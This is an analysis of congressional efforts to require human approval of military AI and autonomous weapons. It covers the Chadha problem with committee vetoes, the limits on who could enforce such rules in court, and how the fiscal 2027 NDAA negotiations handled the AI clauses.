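*INS v. Chadha* (1983) ended the legislative veto. Immigration officials had decided not to deport Jagdish Chadha, a former student who had overstayed his visa, and the House of Representatives voted to overrule them under a statute that gave either chamber that power. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties in this way only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the President.

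The Coons-Reed bill would let the Secretary of Defense exempt an autonomous weapon from the bill's restrictions unless one of the defence committees objected within 30 days. This clause is constitutionally doubtful because the Supreme Court rejected a veto by a full chamber of Congress in INS v. Chadha, and a committee represents less of Congress. It is hard to defend the clause by saying that an objection only leaves an existing ban in place, because Chadha was also deportable until officials made an exception for him.

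In *Chadha* the Court struck down the legislative veto but left intact the officials' power to grant exceptions. If a court did the same here, the Secretary could exempt a weapon by notifying the committees and waiting 30 days, and only Congress as a whole could stop it. The bill could prevent this by stating that the exemption power ends if a court strikes down the committees' power to object.

Gillibrand's version avoids the problem because a joint resolution is ordinary legislation, which *Chadha* expressly requires. It also makes those who want the weapon win Congress's approval first. If the law instead allowed the weapon until Congress passed a resolution against it, the President could veto the resolution and keep the weapon with the support of just over a third of one chamber.

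Committees still block executive decisions informally, because departments need their goodwill for next year's budget. The Pentagon, for example, customarily seeks committee approval before it moves large sums between accounts. In March 2019 the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee refused a request to move $1 billion for barriers on the Mexican border, and the Pentagon moved the money anyway. Such informal understandings are most likely to fail when a President cares most about the outcome.

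### Who could enforce the rule

If a statute required an Under Secretary to approve a targeting system in writing and the armed forces used it without that approval, almost nobody could sue. A citizen who simply objects has no standing, which requires a personal injury that a court can remedy. Members of Congress rarely have standing either. In 2000 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit that several members had brought against Bill Clinton over the bombing of Yugoslavia, reasoning that Congress had its own means of stopping a war. In 2016 a judge dismissed the suit of an Army captain who argued that the war against Islamic State violated the War Powers Resolution.

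People harmed by a strike have a clear injury but face other barriers. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that the US government had linked to Osama bin Laden. The owners sued, saying the strike was a mistake. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to judge whether the factory had been a proper target, calling that a political question. A court would probably give the families in Minab the same answer.

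Courts could once enforce a statute by making an officer pay damages, as the Supreme Court did with a navy captain in *Little v. Barreme*. Federal law now protects officers from most such claims. Courts might still be more willing to review whether a required signature exists than whether a target was well chosen, so a precise procedural duty offers a better chance of review than a standard like "appropriate levels of human judgment".

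Anthropic got into court quickly because the designations hurt its business directly. A supplier can challenge the government's treatment of its contracts within months, while people who are bombed usually can't get a hearing. Contract cases may reveal some facts, but a company sues to protect its own interests and might settle before anyone learns how the military used its product.

In the armed forces, a commander can discipline an officer who skips a required approval, and a court-martial can convict one who disobeys a lawful order or regulation. But military discipline applies only to subordinates, so it can't be used against a President who ignores the rule. A statute would still give officers a clear reason to question an order that arrived without the required approval.

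That leaves Congress, whose individual members can write letters. In June, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new Directive 3000.09 shortened testing or made commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement. But a Secretary has no general legal duty to answer one senator. Committees can issue subpoenas, delay promotions and withhold part of the Secretary's office budget until a report arrives, as the Senate committee tried to do with Hegseth's travel money after Minab.

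Such pressure works only if Congress learns of the breach. The statute should therefore require the Pentagon's inspector general to check a sample of approvals each year and send the results directly to the committees. It could also authorise either chamber to sue over money spent without the required approval. In 2020 a federal appeals court let the House bring a similar suit over border wall spending, but the Supreme Court later vacated that ruling as moot, so whether one chamber can bring such a suit remains unsettled.

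### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The Senate bills of 2026 were partly a way to influence the NDAA. Just Security, a website on law and national security, called them one of the first serious efforts in Congress to establish safeguards for military AI, and called it increasingly likely that the NDAA would include substantive measures.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9. Liang reports that the Republican majority accepted the Coons-Reed language into the basic text. Coons and Reed (2026) had made that easier by arguing, in the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, that the United States must field military AI rapidly to keep up with China and Russia. The committee's draft likewise urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

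The draft would write the directive's existing review process into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. Rocco welcomed the repository and the reviews on behalf of ARI in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*. According to Small Wars Journal, Kelly's provision would in effect override Trump's order to rewrite the directive. Kelly still voted against the bill because of its cost and the administration's conduct in the Iran war.

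The House committee had approved its own version on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Section 1513 of the House version covers more software than the Senate text, including planning tools, but leaves the approval rules to the Secretary.

On 14 July, a motion to open debate on the Senate bill failed by 50 votes to 46 because it needed 60 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its bill on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described the negotiated text it released on 8 December as a product of the House-passed bill and the Senate committee's bill. The stricter AI clauses therefore seem to have entered the final negotiations without having passed the full Senate, which would have made them easier to trade away.

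**It is not yet clear which AI approval clauses survived.** In the table of contents of the U.S. House's negotiated bill, no heading in the first two titles, on procurement and research, mentions human approval of AI. Some headings cover related subjects. Section 226 sets "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed surface vessels. Section 212 concerns deputy directors for the Pentagon's testing office, which the Senate draft would have required to check autonomous weapons.

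The absence of an approval clause from those titles proves little, because Congress put the waiver rule (section 1061 of the 2026 act) and the nuclear policy (section 1638 of the 2025 act) in much later titles. The House committee's clause, section 1513, was also in a much later title. *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law* (Myers, 2026) describes attempts to rein in Hegseth, while The Defense Post reports that the bill puts no limits on the Iran war. These accounts are compatible, since oversight can consist of reports and briefings, but neither establishes what happened to the AI clauses. The joint explanatory statement that accompanies the bill is a good place to check, because negotiators normally use it to list the provisions they dropped.

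The Pentagon's freedom in rewriting Directive 3000.09 will depend on which provisions survived. If the Senate's review process survived and the bill becomes law, the Secretary can add to that process but can't abolish it. If only the House clause survived, the Secretary will choose the approval rules and report on them to Congress. If neither survived, the Pentagon can remove the senior review, and section 1061 won't require it to report the weapons that would once have needed a waiver.
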